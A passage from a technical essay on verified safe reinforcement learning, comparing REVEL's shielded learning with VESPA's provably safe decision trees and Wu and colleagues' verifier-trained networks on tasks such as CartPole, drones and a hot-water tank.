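| MountainCarContinuous: runs fully proved | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |

The counterexamples sped up progress on CartPole. The loop that used them reached a mean of 85 proved steps after two rounds, while the loop without them needed ten. But no run produced a proof for all 200 steps, usually because the verifier ran out of memory. The trees may be safer than these figures suggest. The VESPA team split the start states behind a first failure into 16 smaller boxes, and in 16 of 21 cases every box passed the original failure point, so the verifier's over-estimation had caused many of the early failures.

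The longer proofs came with a lower average return on CartPole. Retraining episodes stop at 200 steps, while the return is measured over up to 500, so a tree that lets the cart drift slowly off its track could do well in retraining and still fail later. The median return was 492, so a minority of the trees account for most of the drop. This is a risk with bounded-time guarantees in general, because training towards a fixed horizon does not reward a policy for behaving well beyond it.

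The MountainCarContinuous result is a full proof that covers every start position, whereas related proofs covered only 15% to 30% of them. However, the proven property is that the car reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps, whereas REVEL's mountain-car task requires the car to avoid a danger. The counterexamples also helped less here. In matched pairs of runs, both loops found a proof in 42 pairs, only the loop with counterexamples did in 11, and only the loop without them did in 4. If the two loops were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12% of the time.

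### Failures that testing misses

CartPole gives a point for every step until the pole falls too far or the cart leaves its track, so the return measures safety directly. The VESPA team took six trees that averaged at least 490 points out of 500, including three from VIPER, which copies networks into trees. Although their returns were nearly perfect, the verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and one proof stopped after 27.

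A failed proof can be a false alarm, so they also searched for real failures. One of the VIPER trees failed within 200 steps from 12 of 100 million sampled start states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding such a failure. Whether this failure rate matters depends on the use. Many machines fail more often than once in eight million runs, but a designer who had run only 1,000 episodes could not distinguish this tree from one that fails a thousand times as often.

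### Training a network to pass the verifier

The other alternative is to keep the network and prove it safe. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) tried this for environments whose dynamics are a known neural network. They trained the policy to be provably safe at step 1, then at step 2, and so on up to a target step.

In each phase, a verifier computes bounds on the states that the policy can reach from each part of the start region. Where the bounds overlap the unsafe region, training adds a penalty. Suppose an obstacle occupies positions 4 to 5, and the verifier bounds the robot's position between 3.5 and 4.2. The penalty is (4.2 − 4) × (5 − 3.5) = 0.3, and it falls to zero once the upper bound drops to 4. Because the bounds depend smoothly on the network's weights almost everywhere, gradient descent can reduce the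 penalty along with the task loss. Wu and colleagues also store the parts of the start region whose bounds came close to the unsafe region in earlier phases and keep training on them, since a policy that learns to be safe at step 30 may otherwise become unsafe at step 12.

Proofs over many steps are slow because the verifier has to treat the policy and the environment as one very deep network. Wu and colleagues shorten the calculation by reusing earlier results. To bound step 20, for example, the verifier can start from the box it already computed for step 15 and analyse only the last five steps. On a lane-following task, 20 rounds of training with 20-step bounds took 25 seconds with reuse and 186 seconds without it for one start region. This method reuses results only within the proof for one policy, whereas REVEL would benefit from incremental verification between successive policies.

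When a single network can't be proved safe from every start state, Wu and colleagues keep it for the states where the proof succeeds and train further copies for the rest. The agent picks its network based on where it starts. For a drone flying in three dimensions, one network was provably safe from 75% of the start region, and several together were provably safe from all of it.

The next table compares the method's proved horizon with the longest achieved by any of six other safe learning methods. The last two columns give its average reward and the highest average reward among the other methods.

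| Task | State variables | Steps proved | Best other method | Reward | Best other reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Car, moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D drone, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The other methods did not train their policies to pass a verifier, so the table mainly shows how much such training helps. The table also weakens the 2020 judgement that verifying networks inside the learning loop is infeasible, at least for systems of this size. But the proof for the 3D drone covers only the first 15 of an episode's 500 steps. For the remaining 485, the evidence is that none of 10 million sampled starts led to a failure. The tree that failed from 12 in 100 million starts would have passed a test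 of that size about 30% of the time.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Verifiers now handle single decisions well. They can prove, for instance, that a robot with an obstacle straight ahead will never choose to go forward, even if its sensors are slightly off. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues describe such tools as the most mature in the field. A robot can still crash when its policy passes this check at every step, because small errors add up. The size of the system still limits proofs over many steps, and researchers have no standard set of tasks for comparing them.

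Speed is no longer the main obstacle on moderately large systems. Shen and Chou's tool took about 0.2 seconds to bound the states that a group of six simulated drones, with 72 state variables in all, could reach within 100 steps. For the position variables, the bounds were on average only 1.37 times as wide as the range found by dense sampling. Longer horizons are harder. When Shen and Chou extended the horizon fivefold for a drone with a neural controller, the bounds grew to infinity in 42% of cases, and splitting the start region reduced this only to 24%.

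An invariant avoids the problem of long horizons. Li and colleagues show how to verify one for a neural policy with a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that must shrink at every step. For the car under a = 4 − 5v, without disturbances, the distance between the speed and 0.8 is such a function, since it halves at every step. A speed that starts between 0.6 and 1.0 therefore stays in that range forever. For harder systems, a second network can represent the function and be trained together with the policy. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) takes a related approach, but notes that exact verification of such conditions is hard to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks.

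### A shield that has to stay

The VESPA team objects that REVEL's shield moves the verification problem elsewhere. Somebody still has to prove the shield safe, and it must stay in place for as long as the agent is in use, whereas a verified tree can run alone. Marzari and colleagues make a similar point about methods that pair a neural policy with a safety certificate, which they say "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

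REVEL is designed to move the burden, and a proof about a tree or a network depends on a model of the environment just as REVEL's does. The objection about deployment is more serious, because REVEL's monitor has to run at every step, while a tree needs only a few comparisons.

A designer who wants a simpler system can deploy REVEL's last symbolic policy without the network or monitor. That policy has its own proof, so it is safe on its own, like VESPA's trees. The system would lose any performance that the program failed to copy from the network, and REVEL's experiments did not measure this loss.

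### Before the proof exists

REVEL's defenders can reply that VESPA and Wu and colleagues prove only the finished policy safe, so unproved candidates control the agent during training. On CartPole, the initial tree trains for 50 million steps with no protection. Each round of retraining runs for 100,000 more steps before the verifier checks the result, and an episode ends with a 100-point penalty when the agent reaches an unsafe state. Failures are thus a normal part of training, and VESPA even starts half of the retraining episodes in situations that the current tree is expected to get wrong. On a physical machine, an engineer would have to deliberately start the pole falling thousands of times.

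Unsafe behavior during training is harmless in a simulator, and the designer can build one because both methods assume that the dynamics are known. If the simulator is accurate, the agent can fail in it as often as necessary and enter the real world only after its policy is proved safe. Safe exploration then has no value, including in REVEL's own benchmarks, which are all simulations.

The reply is convincing when the designer knows enough to prove safety but not enough to simulate the task, as with the hot-water tank from the first section. The tank's P# is easy to write down, but how the heater's energy use depends on the water level can be learned only by running the real tank. A tree that has not been proved safe might let the tank overflow during learning, while REVEL's monitor would prevent this from the first step.

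This protection might be possible without a network. REVEL's project step already trains a symbolic policy by gradients, inside a box of parameters that the verifier has proved safe. If that step minimized the task's cost instead of the difference from a network, it would train the program directly. The agent could also explore by trying different parameters from the box, since every policy in it is safe. But every gradient step would need a new proof, whereas in most of REVEL's experiments the network trained for about 20,000 steps between shields without needing any.
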